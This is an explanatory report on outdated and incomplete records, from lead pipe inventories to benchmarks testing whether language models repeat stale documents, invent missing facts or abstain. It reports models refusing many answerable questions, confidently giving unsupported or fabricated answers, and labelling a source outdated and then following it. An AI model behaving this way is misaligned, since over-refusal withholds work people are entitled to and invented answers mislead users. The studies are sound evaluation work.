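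Some checks have to go to records that look fine. In 2019, crews in Flint checked homes that a model had rated unlikely to have hazardous lines and found them at 3% of those homes. Accidents may provide a cheaper sample. *Low-Cost Representative Sampling for a Natural Gas Distribution System in Transition* compares gas service lines that diggers had damaged with a utility's whole network. The median installation year for steel lines was 1956 among the damaged ones and 1959 overall. A crew repairing a damaged pipe could also check its record, and the choice of pipe wouldn't depend on whether the record looked wrong. This sample would still leave out places where nobody digs.

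### New York's predicted pipes

Other American cities have since used predictions to fill in official records. Federal rules required water utilities to publish an inventory of their service lines by October 2024 and allowed them to use a statistical model to determine a pipe's material. New York State publishes the method used for each address. In *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification*, Sohail (2026) used this information to compare the model-based entries with what crews had found in the same places.

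The audit covers 153 localities with at least 100 model-based entries each. In 75 of them, every model-based entry had the same value. This can be correct in a town without lead pipes, and in 68 of the 75 the physical checks either agreed or were too few to tell. In the other seven, crews had checked at least 200 lines and found lead in at least 1%. The result in one of these, Troy, could easily be chance. The other six were East Rochester and the five boroughs of New York City. In East Rochester, a village, crews dug up 557 lines and found lead in 9.7%, but none of the 472 model-based entries recorded any.

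New York City's entries for the public portion break down as follows:

| Basis of the entry | Addresses | Recorded as lead | Median year of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older records | 532,906 | 19.8% | 1931 |
| Field inspection | 95,087 | 8.5% | 1931 |
| Excavation | 72,174 | 9.9% | 1930 |
| Not verified | 70,529 | 0% (all unknown) | 1930 |
| Predictive model | 43,215 | 0% | 1984 |

These are rates of recorded lead, not error rates. The older records and the physical checks cover different houses, so even the difference between their rates doesn't show that the records overstate lead.

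All 43,215 model-based entries read "Known Other", meaning the pipe isn't lead but nobody has named the material. Much of the difference is legitimate, since the model-based entries tend to cover newer buildings. But 7,782 of them are for buildings from before 1940, and crews found lead at 12.9% of the buildings they checked from that period. At that rate, about 1,000 of those entries would be wrong. Sohail's estimates for all the model-based entries, adjusted for building age, range from about 1,150 to 1,450 lead lines.

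Even at the highest of these estimates, about 97% of the entries would be correct. An inventory with that error rate could be useful if it marked the entries most likely to be wrong, but the city recorded none of them as lead or even unknown. The state's template has a value for pipes that could be lead, and the state asks utilities in its guidance for the model's confidence interval.

The audit can't show how accurate any model was, because only 66 addresses in the state, one of them in New York City, had both a model-based entry and a physical check. The city's model may have been wrong, or the city may have sent crews to the uncertain cases and used the model only for the clear ones. The model may also have produced sensible probabilities that the filing system discarded. If crews chose to dig at the houses on a street that seemed more likely to have lead, the estimate of missed lead is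 too high.

In an archived copy of the inventory from June 2025, the city had model-based entries only for the customer's side of each line, and the public side was blank. By August 2026, the public side had the same values. Someone comparing the two columns would find perfect agreement, but only because the public-side values were copied from entries for a different pipe.

Crews had checked nothing in 23 of the 153 localities, which together had 40,468 model-based entries. One was Poughkeepsie, where these entries recorded lead at 82% of 7,189 addresses. The Poughkeepsie entries could be just as wrong in the other direction.

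### Outdated comments in software

Examples are much easier to collect from software. Programmers write comments that describe what their code does, and sometimes change the code without updating the comment, which leaves the comment as a stale record. A program can parse the code, and the project's history contains every earlier version of the code and comments.

Panthaplackel, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code*, built a dataset of 40,688 examples from 1,518 open-source Java projects without having people check each one. They assumed that an old comment had become wrong if a programmer changed it together with the code, and that it was still right if the programmer changed only the code. Both assumptions sometimes fail, since people also reword correct comments and forget to fix wrong ones, so the researchers checked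 300 test examples by hand.

The researchers compared models given only the current code with models also given what had changed. On the hand-checked examples, half of which had outdated comments, the best model without the change was right 67% of the time. One of the researchers' own designs was right 62% of the time without the change and 82% with it. Even a simple rule that flagged a comment if it contained a word just deleted from the code reached 76%, which suggests that for this task, knowing what had changed mattered more than a sophisticated comparison of the comment with the code.

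Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2025), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*, trained a better detector from CodeT5+, a small language model for code. They labelled each part of a change as added, deleted, replaced or kept, and gave the model the old code and the new code separately along with the comment. They trained it to return the probability that the comment was out of date. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of outdated comments caught), was 90.9% on the original data and 93.4% on a cleaned version with 22,360 examples. Without the labelled changes, the score on the cleaned version fell to 90.2%. The detector has about 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and it beat three models with roughly 7 billion parameters that the researchers had trained on the same examples, the best of which scored 88.5%.

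These scores depend on a test set in which half the comments are outdated. On the cleaned data, the detector caught about 93% of outdated comments and wrongly flagged about 6% of good ones. If only 5% of comments were outdated, the detector would raise about 46 correct flags and 56 false ones per 1,000 comments, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. A detector for building records would have the same problem wherever most records are right.

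### Signals that a language model could read

Building age was among the strongest signals in Flint and also mattered in New York, but a building and its pipe aren't always the same age. New York crews found lead at 3.0% of buildings from after 2000 and at only 1.5% of those from 1980 to 2000, perhaps because some new buildings stand over old pipes. A language model can read the date on a drawing, but it can't get the house's construction date from the drawing unless the system also supplies the tax record.

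Neighbourhood is even harder to get from a document. A map shows an address, but the useful information is what crews found next door. Those findings are also less useful for predicting lines farther away. Sohail trained a simple model on location and building type and measured how often it ranked a lead line above a line without lead, where guessing would give 50%. The model did so 74% of the time when the test homes were in different one-kilometre blocks from the training homes, and 64% of the time with five-kilometre blocks.

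The type of record is much easier to recognize. A language model can notice "Copper/?" on a Flint card, or that a label doesn't specify which portion of the pipe it describes. It could also learn that an installation year of 1800 in a gas company's database usually means nobody knew the year. But it couldn't learn from the card alone that 90% of the "Unknown" homes crews checked had lead in the public portion. Crews had to dig to find that out, and blank cards in another city might mean something different.

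A language model can also spot disagreement between sources if it has both. The software studies suggest that the most useful second source is an account of what has changed since the record was written. For the 1987 gas map, that would be the council's road-widening drawings, which the assistant could compare with the map if the search found them. But a street has no complete history of its changes, so finding no drawings wouldn't show that the kerb hadn't moved.

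## Testing how a model treats outdated information

Even if the search finds the council's road-widening drawings, the assistant still has to use them. A language model with an outdated document in its prompt may repeat it, ignore it or express doubt about it. If the model answers wrongly, it might have done so without the document too, so a tester has to ask the same question with and without the document to measure its effect.

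### Counting the answers that an old document changes

In their study of stale documents, Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. Each case has a question, a current answer and an old answer, with a short document supporting each answer.

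Let E be the set of questions that a model answers correctly without any document. The poisoning rate is the share of these that it gets wrong once it has the outdated document:

P = (1/|E|) × Σ 1[answer with outdated document ≠ current answer]

The sum runs over the questions in E, and the bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly by itself. When given the outdated document and told to follow it, the model got 39 of those 51 wrong, so P = 39/51, or 76%. The other 36 questions don't count because the model had already got them wrong, so there was no correct answer to overturn.

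The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The neutral prompt introduced the document only as retrieved documentation from a given year. The other added, "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation." With the neutral prompt, the document flipped 19 of 51 medical answers (37%) for Qwen and 16 of 53 (30%) for the similarly small Llama-3.1-8B. The added instruction raised these to 38 (75%) and 35 (66%). In each model, 19 more answers went wrong and none recovered.

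The higher figures partly measure obedience, because the prompt told the model to follow the outdated document. The neutral figures are a better measure of the model's own judgement. They are also lower for Llama outside medicine, at 15–17%, while Qwen's range from 29% to 44%. Calling the document "most current", without any instruction to follow it, raised Qwen's medical rate from 37% to 61% but hardly affected Llama's.

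The table gives the rates with the follow instruction, with the number of flipped answers out of those the model first got right.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39/51) | 62% (34/55) | 35% (17/48) | 54% (20/37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47/55) | 61% (33/54) | 25% (12/48) | 41% (16/39) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37/56) | 20% (12/60) | 29% (11/38) | 42% (20/48) |
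| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58/64) | 35% (26/75) | 17% (7/42) | 41% (21/51) |

The larger models, with about nine times as many parameters, were not reliably safer. Knowing the subject well did not protect a model either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in 2026, answered 92–100% of the questions correctly without a document, but an outdated document flipped 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It did much better in other fields, where outdated documents flipped 12 of 46 answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small.

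To test whether any document would have confused the models, Ahmed and colleagues replaced each outdated medical document with its current counterpart and kept the follow instruction. None of the six models they tested lost a correct answer, and the current document corrected 97–100% of the answers that had been wrong. The models could use current documents well, and they used the outdated ones in much the same way.

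Another language model graded the answers. It agreed with human graders on 92.5% of a sample of 200, but on only 84% of those about platform policy, so individual rates could be off by several percentage points. An error of that size would not explain a rise from 30% to 66%. A bigger limitation is that the documents were short. A real manual has a cover, a revision history and references to other equipment, any of which might reveal its age or make it more persuasive.

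### Old and new documents together

A document store often contains both old and new versions of a record, as the university's files did after staff replaced a machine. *HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a large test of this built from Wikipedia. The researchers compared monthly copies of its articles, starting with June and July 2024, using a program to find sentences that had changed. A small language model then separated factual changes from rewording, and a larger one turned each factual change into a question with an old and a new answer. For example, after the basketball player Russell Westbrook moved from Los Angeles to Denver, the question was which team he plays for. The collection has 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents, and the researchers tested models on 10,000 of the questions.

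A correct answer scored 1, an admission of uncertainty 0, and a wrong or misleading answer −1. The prompt included today's date, each passage's last-modified date, and an instruction to prefer the most current information. The table compares prompts that contain two passages. One passage always contains the current answer, and the other either covers a similar subject without answering the question or gives an outdated version of the answer. Each cell gives the percentages of correct and harmful answers, then the score.

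| Model | Current and irrelevant passage | Current and outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93 correct, 4 harmful, score 89 | 83 correct, 10 harmful, score 73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 correct, 5 harmful, score 86 | 68 correct, 17 harmful, score 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80 correct, 4 harmful, score 76 | 56 correct, 22 harmful, score 34 |

Adding more irrelevant passages lowered scores only slightly. Llama-3.1-70B still scored 88 with six of them. An outdated passage does more harm than an irrelevant one because it looks like an answer to the question.

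The order of the passages also mattered, but the better order differed between models, so a developer who tuned it for one model could make another much worse. With only the current and outdated passages in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B scored 84 when the newest came first and 61 when it came last, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 8 with the newest first and 62 with it last.

Without any adjustment for date, the top five search results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Favouring recent documents cut the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also cut the share with a current one to 70%. When the search returned only outdated passages, the models often gave confident wrong answers, more often than when it returned nothing useful.

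In another test, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaced a lower-numbered one about the same fact. When given the current statement and three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-14B each answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3's to 87.8%. In all 50 errors, the models gave the obsolete value.

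The newer model did much better, so a developer should test the model that the assistant will use instead of relying on figures for an older one. In this test, the current facts are invented, and the obsolete ones are often true. One question asks who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the expected answer is Thomas Kyd because a later statement replaced Beaumarchais with him. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on the outdated statement, or it may have learned who wrote the play during training. Poikarayil and colleagues point out that questions about unfamiliar things would distinguish these two causes.

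### Noticing a problem and acting on it

A model can recognize that a document is outdated and still repeat its advice. Ahmed and colleagues showed two models each medical document, with its date and the date of the question, and asked whether the document was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B called all 87 outdated documents superseded. But with the follow instruction, it gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it could answer correctly on its own, and 32 of those wrong answers were the old recommendation.

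Llama called every outdated document superseded, but it had not really recognized them, because it also called 39 of the 87 current ones (45%) superseded. Used as a flagging system, it would raise a false alarm on all of those. Qwen2.5-7B called only one outdated document superseded but chose "uncertain" for another 76. Treating both labels as a warning would make a useful flag, catching 77 of 87 outdated documents with one false alarm. Yet among the questions whose outdated document Qwen had marked uncertain, there were 49 it could answer correctly without the document, and it got 36 of those wrong when told to follow the document.

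The models gave the labels and the answers in separate prompts, so a model that had just written "superseded" might have answered more carefully. HOH contains similar evidence, though. When Llama-3.1-70B identified the old passage as outdated and the new one as current, 4% of its answers were harmful, compared with 36% when it identified only the old one as outdated. These are different sets of questions, and the second set may be harder, but identifying a passage as outdated doesn't give a model the current answer. Ahmed and colleagues found that stating when a document stopped applying helped large models much more than giving dates alone.

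A test for flags therefore has to examine the whole answer, which some common scoring methods can't do. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) counts an error whenever the answer contains the old value and not the current one. Suppose the assistant writes, "The map shows 1.5 metres, but the kerb may have moved, so dig a trial hole." Here 1.5 metres is the old value and the current one is missing, so this method would score a good flag as a stale answer. The poisoning rate also counts an unclear answer as wrong.

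Counting only stale answers has the opposite weakness, since a model can avoid them by refusing to answer. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports tests on software facts that change, including settings and version numbers. An ordinary RAG system gave the old value for 5–30% of questions when it could decline, and for 15–40% when it had to answer. *When Old Facts Return* also reports that refusing more often can lower the stale-answer rate while making a system less useful. A fair test reports stale answers, refusals and correct answers together.

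### Where a model's own knowledge ends

A model's own knowledge can also be outdated, even when it isn't given a document. Ahmed and colleagues compared models' accuracy on 33 medical reversals settled years before the models' training with their accuracy on 87 more recent ones. Accuracy fell from 100% on the settled cases to 64% on the recent ones for Llama-3.1-8B, 76% for GPT-4o, and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The drop was statistically significant for ten of twelve models. The two sets contain different questions, so the recent ones may also be harder.

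A developer's stated cutoff isn't a reliable guide to where a model's knowledge of events ends. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured that point with 1,713 questions about news events since 2021, roughly seven a week. Nobody could have known the answers before the events happened. They graded each of the model's answers from 0 to 2, sorted the scores by date, and used an algorithm to find where the average suddenly dropped.

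Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.1, but the 70-billion-parameter version's scores dropped in February and again in September 2023. OpenAI gives July 2024 for its open model gpt-oss-120b, but that model's scores dropped in September 2023. When the researchers asked the model for its cutoff, it answered September 2021. On Pęzik and colleagues' leaderboard, GPT-5 averaged 1.86 on events from May 2024, 0.91 for July and 0.51 for September, the last month before its stated cutoff.

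The researchers suggest that developers add knowledge in several stages of training, which would leave several partial cutoffs. The last few months before a cutoff are also likely to be thinly covered, because people keep writing about an event for years. Either way, a model's training data may cover a rule from 2022 well and its 2023 replacement poorly.

After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions, while gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% after its own and usually got the rest wrong. These measurements aren't exact, since models sometimes guess correctly, the grading model makes mistakes, and refusals can hide knowledge that a model has.

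Outdated information can matter in a workplace even when nobody asks about news. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model answered from older, less protective American standards. It didn't mention that the European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, or indicate that the information it gave might be old.

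The answer key can also go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five popular tests of factual knowledge against current web sources. Among questions whose answers change over time, 24% to 64% of the official answers were outdated, depending on the test. A reviewer calculated that these outdated answers affect 0.8% to 8.8% of all the questions in each test. The researchers replied that the smaller figures understate the harm, because models lose marks on the affected questions for giving correct answers.

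In a test about buildings, the equivalent mistake would be to use the as-built drawings as the answer key, which would penalize a model for correctly doubting them.

### Why a pipe is different from a medical guideline

If a tester asks a model where the gas main runs in 1,000 named streets, without giving it any maps, a well-behaved model declines every time because it never learned where the pipes are. The set E is then empty, and the poisoning rate is undefined (0/0). The 30% and 37% figures don't apply to the 1987 map, even as a rough guess, because they measure how often a document displaces something the model had learned.

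Questions with only a few possible answers can hide this problem. A model that guessed "lead" for every service line would have been right about most of the homes crews checked in Flint. If a city card reading "Copper" changed the model's answer, a tester could count that as poisoning, even though the card only replaced a lucky guess.

A worked example shows how much an independent memory is worth. Suppose 80% of the documents in a collection are still valid, a model without documents is right 90% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and every question has two possible answers. If the model and a document disagree, exactly one of them is right:

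P(document right | they disagree) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

The chance that the document is right falls from 80% to 31% if a second answer disagrees with it, and rises to about 97% if the two agree. For the gas main, the model has no second answer to compare, so the chance stays at 80% unless the record or something else in the file gives a reason to change it.

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) tested a system that compares a model's own knowledge with a supplied text, given an estimate of how often such texts are right. On general knowledge, it beat the best rival method by up to 26 points, measured as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It did worse when the model had little useful knowledge of its own. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, the model alone was wrong 60% of the time, which Pham and Tran described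 as leaving "nothing to merge", and the system scored 2.0, against 11.4 for simply having the model read the text.

Their other results show why the mix of documents in a test matters. Most methods that relied on the supplied text scored between 64 and 72 when it was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. If 90% of the texts are right, a method that scores 70 on right texts and −65 on wrong ones averages 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 65 = 56.5, which looks respectable. If half are right, it averages 2.5. A test made up entirely of stale records measures how badly a model fails on them, but not how well the assistant would do with an owner's actual files.

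### What should carry over to buildings

Putting an old document beside a new one should also worsen answers about equipment the model has no memory of. In HOH, most of the facts changed after Llama 3.1's stated cutoff, so the model had to get the new answer from the passages, just as an assistant would have to get a replacement pump's settings from the new manual. The size of the effect may differ, because a model might remember Westbrook's old team, which would make it favour the outdated passage, but it won't remember the old pump.

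An instruction to answer from the records probably has an effect here too, but a different one. The model has no prior knowledge of a pipe's position, so the instruction can't override that knowledge and make a correct answer wrong. It could still discourage the model from mentioning that the kerb has moved. None of these studies tested that, but it would be easy to check by running the same records with and without the instruction. Models can also label a source without acting on the label, which should be a concern for any assistant that judges a record in one step and writes the answer in another.

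Qwen's success with the "uncertain" label is much less likely to carry over to site records. It may have doubted the outdated medical advice because the advice conflicted with what it had learned in training. It could similarly doubt a manual that cites a withdrawn safety standard, or a drawing that shows a discontinued product. The poisoning results apply fairly directly to cases like these, where general knowledge helps, but a model can't use general knowledge to tell that a particular main is a metre from its mapped position.

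Tests of personal assistants come closer to the contractor's problem, because a model can't have learned a private user's circumstances in training. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 scenarios in which later information makes something an assistant has stored about its user out of date. It tested whether models noticed the change, rejected questions that assumed the old situation, and acted on the new one. Models often accepted the outdated assumption and struggled when a change in one fact should have cast doubt on another. The road-widening drawings present the same difficulty, because they change what the gas main's recorded distance from the kerb means without ever mentioning the main.

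A developer could build a similar test for utilities with invented streets, so that the model could have no memory of them. Each street would have a gas map giving the main's distance from the kerb, and half would also have a council drawing showing that the kerb had since moved. The main would stay where it was, and the tester would know its position. Instead of the poisoning rate, the tester would measure how often the model repeats the old distance without a flag when the kerb has moved, and how often it raises a flag when nothing has changed. The test could show whether a model connects the gas map with the council drawing, but not how often real kerbs move without leaving any drawing for the search to find.

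## Testing how a model treats missing or partial information

The contractor next asks how deep the gas main is, but the 1987 map gives no depth. A language model should find a missing figure easier to detect than an outdated one, because the map itself shows that the depth is missing, while nothing on it would show that a kerb has since moved. Models do often notice such gaps, especially when the prompt tells them to look. They notice far fewer when there are several documents to read, or when the text contains something that looks like an answer.

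### Relevant but not sufficient

A search for the main's depth will return the 1987 map, because no other document describes that pipe. The map is relevant to the question but can't settle it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, turn this distinction into a definition. A question Q and a supplied text C have sufficient context if and only if

there exists an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C

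A′ is "plausible" if it could answer the question, as a length could when the question asks for a depth. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, so a program can check every question an assistant receives.

The 1987 map is sufficient to answer how far the main is from the kerb, but not how deep it is. The usual depth is 750 millimetres, but that figure isn't on the map, so the map is still insufficient for the depth. If the search also returns the 2009 drawing, which shows the main on the other side of the street, the two documents together are insufficient even for the position because they contradict each other.

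The definition of sufficiency deliberately allows the text to contain a wrong answer. After the council moves the kerb, the map therefore still counts as sufficient for answering a question about the distance, and even a perfect sufficiency check would not flag the outdated figure.

Language models can apply the definition fairly well. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases after seeing one worked example. Insufficient text is common. In one of Joren and colleagues' three question sets, the supplied passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

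The researchers then compared models' answers with and without passages. Adding passages lowered the abstention rate from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this drop is desirable, since a model should stop abstaining once it has the answer. But the models also gave wrong answers to many questions whose passages were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suspect that having any text at all makes a model more confident. If so, a model that declines to give a depth when it has no documents might give one after reading a map that doesn't contain it.

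The models still correctly answered 35–62% of the questions for which they had insufficient information, mostly because they already knew the answers, and sometimes because there were only two to choose from. Abstaining on all of these questions would lose those correct answers, so the researchers consider both whether the information is sufficient and how confident the model is. A model doesn't already know about one particular buried pipe, so the contractor's assistant would lose far fewer correct answers by always abstaining when information is insufficient.

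### Reasoning models

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this hurt performance on the questions in AbstentionBench, even though a model that works step by step has more chances to notice that a number is missing.

Questions in one category of the collection, underspecified context, resemble incomplete records. The researchers made some of these questions by taking mathematics and science problems with known answers and deleting the facts that came before the final question. Similarly, a dog owner might ask how much of a drug to give her dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight.

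The researchers compared two open reasoning models from early 2025 with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science, which their training had emphasised. They often invented the missing fact. Their written reasoning expressed more doubt than their final answers did. Llama similarly labelled medical documents as superseded and then repeated their advice. When the researchers gave one of the models more room to reason, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

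Model size made almost no difference to abstention. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. Training did matter, and it sometimes made abstention worse. The developers of Tülu, a series of open models, released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question but fell sharply on questions with underspecified context during the first stage, in which the model imitates example conversations. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples contained too few questions with missing facts.

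The finding about reasoning comes from only two models, both now old, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. A later test of Claude Sonnet 4 found that extra reasoning changed its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Longer reasoning may not always harm abstention, but none of these results suggest that it fixes the problem. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many more unwarranted refusals.

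### Noticing a fault and naming it

The Claude result comes from Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*. They started with questions that strong models could answer from the supplied text, then used language models to damage the question or the text in one of 176 ways. The 176 ways cover six types of fault, each at three strengths. A model should still answer at the lowest strength, because the fault is minor, and refuse at the other two. When it refuses, it also has to pick the right reason from a list.

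The table applies the six types to the gas map and gives the average results for questions that models should have refused. "Named" is the share they refused for the right reason, and "answered" is the share they answered anyway. They refused the rest for the wrong reason.

| Fault | Example with the gas map | One passage: named / answered | Several documents: named / answered |
|---|---|---|---|
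| Missing information | The map gives no depth | 88% / 12% | 29% / 57% |
| Contradiction | Two maps put the main on opposite sides of the street | 83% / 12% | 42% / 44% |
| False premise | The contractor asks about the cast-iron main, and the map lists it as plastic | 53% / 4% | 53% / 12% |
| Opinion or prediction | The contractor asks whether the main will last 20 more years | 50% / 10% | 26% / 33% |
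| Ambiguity | The town has two streets called Mill Lane | 31% / 50% | 38% / 32% |
| Wrong level of detail | The contractor asks for the depth along the whole street, and the map gives it at one point | 8% / 6% | 3% / 53% |

Noticing a problem and identifying it were separate skills. With one passage, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. When it refused, it gave the right reason only 54% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall, refusing for the right reason in 73.0% of cases.

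The model's reason for flagging a record matters because the flag has to include the check that would settle the doubt. If the depth is missing, the contractor needs a trial hole, but if two maps disagree, someone may be able to settle it in the office by finding out which one came from a survey. Some errors in naming the reason are harmless. When a record had the wrong level of detail, models usually described the information as missing, but a contractor who reads "the map doesn't give the depth at your trench" is no worse off for that mistake.

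The missing-information row is more worrying. Models handled these gaps well with one passage but still answered 57% of the time with several documents. The best model with several documents, DeepSeek-R1, refused for the right reason in 47.4% of all cases that called for refusal, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1%. An assistant that searches an owner's files will usually work with several documents.

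The two halves of the test differ in more than the number of documents. The one-passage questions ask for short facts, while the others need longer answers from documents on subjects such as law and finance. A human checker also approved fewer of the damaged examples in the second half (88.3%, against 93.1%), so a few of them may have been answerable. Such flawed examples could explain a few percentage points, but hardly a rise from 12% to 57%.

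None of the six faults covers a text that was accurate when written but is now out of date, if it contains no sign of a problem. Under the test's rules, a model should therefore answer from such a text, such as an outdated map.

### When an instruction to abstain works

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model to abstain if the text doesn't contain the answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, including the Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B of the stale-document tests. He took 1,000 questions with known answers and asked each one with different sets of five passages:

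- In the supportive set, all five passages came from the correct source.
- In the degraded set, two of the five were on a similar subject but didn't contain the answer.
- In the missing set, none of the five contained the answer.
- In the misleading set, four didn't contain the answer, and the fifth was a correct passage in which Setiawan had replaced the answer with a wrong one.

For a question about who sang a song, for example, the passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn and was otherwise unchanged. A clean replacement was possible for 532 of the questions.

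With the instruction, the models answered 0–1% of questions when the evidence was missing, but an average of 41.6% when it was misleading. Of the answers given with misleading evidence, 63% repeated the planted name. Asking the models to reason first about whether the passages were sufficient reduced the 41.6% only to 37.8%. Checking for sufficiency can't identify a misleading passage, because such a passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition.

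Some of those answers were arguably not mistakes. If one passage gives a name, the other four don't mention one and the model doesn't know the singer, it has no good reason to doubt the passage. Setiawan counts every answer in this condition as a failure, even a correct one, so passing the test partly requires something no reader could do. The results were better on a set of questions that require linking several facts, perhaps because a replaced name no longer fitted the other facts.

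The instruction also made the models withhold some correct answers. When all five passages were correct, the share of questions the models answered fell from 91.7% to 79.3%. Slightly more than half of the 378 answers that became abstentions had been wrong, but about 173 had been correct, or about 6% of the 3,000 answers the three models could have given.

Setiawan also tried a check for incorrect passages. The model answers once from the passages and once from memory, and abstains if it is confident in its memory and the two answers conflict. This cut the share of misleading questions that the models answered to 13.3%, but it also made them abstain on half of the questions they could answer correctly from good passages.

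The check works only if the model has an answer from memory. On one set of questions, it lowered Llama's rate of answering misleading passages from 74.3% to 10.4%. Phi-4-mini, the smallest model, had no answer from memory for 95% of another set, and there the check made almost no difference (13.6% before, 13.0% after). The contractor's assistant also lacks answers from memory, so the instruction works well for the missing depth but does not help with the distance from the kerb.

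### Questions that a record half answers

A real request often combines several questions. The contractor might ask how far the main is from the kerb, how deep it is, and whether any service pipes cross the trench. The map shows only the distance from the kerb. A good reply includes the 1.5 metres with a flag about the kerb, a statement that the map doesn't record depth, and a warning that such maps usually leave out service pipes.

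A single verdict can't properly score a reply when the map answers only part of the request. The map is insufficient for the whole request under Joren and colleagues' definition, so a test based on it would reward a reply that refused everything, leaving the contractor without the distance that the map does give. A test that accepts any partial answer as abstention might pass a reply that correctly says the map has no service pipes but invents a depth.

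For a small pilot in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote five three-part questions on subjects such as visas and university admissions, and scored the answer to each part separately. He supplied reference text that covered one, two or all three parts. He intended the partial texts to tempt a model into an inference they didn't support. One stated that a visa applicant pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but didn't explain what the payment buys. A model might easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

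One experiment tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt only supplied the reference text, Claude made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the text didn't cover, and Llama about 90%. Adding one sentence that told the model to answer only from the text, and to say so where the text didn't cover something, reduced the rates to 0% and 6%. Claude lost no correct answers, but Llama didn't answer 7% of the parts it could have answered.

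Even 6% adds up in a long request. If a maintenance plan involves ten facts that the manuals don't contain, and the model invents each one with a 6% chance independently of the others, the chance of at least one invention is

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%

The errors in the pilot clustered in two of the five subjects, so the true error rate could be quite different. Even if the rate per fact is low, a document can still contain errors.

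With the added sentence, most of the remaining errors were overstatements. Given a text saying that many job sites prohibit bots, the model answered with a flat "no". It also turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a requirement of 6.5. The same mistake would matter a great deal with physical records, where a small qualifier may be the only warning. For example, a model that read "Copper/?" on a Flint index card and answered "copper" would hide the surveyor's uncertainty.

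Overstatement is also hard to measure. When Mohammadi used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade the replies, it found an added or strengthened claim in 2% of Claude's answers on covered parts and 8% of Llama's. A stronger grader found one in 17% and 19% of the same answers. Whether the two models differed depended on the grader. Without the added sentence, the first grader marked 54% of Claude's parts and 44% of Llama's as correct, while the second marked 30% and 32%. Mohammadi's own labels agreed with the graders on only 20 and 22 of 30 parts, so a developer would need people to check a sample by hand before trusting either grader's figures.

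RAGAS faithfulness, a standard automatic score that measures the share of a reply's statements that the source supports, did worse. It marked down all 20 replies that Mohammadi tested, including five that he considered faultless, partly because it counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. Tuning an assistant to raise this score would therefore teach it not to flag gaps.

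### Answering with no record at all

If the search finds nothing, the model has only its training to rely on. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures what happens then with 3,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health, engineering and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

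Correct answers don't count at all. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one.

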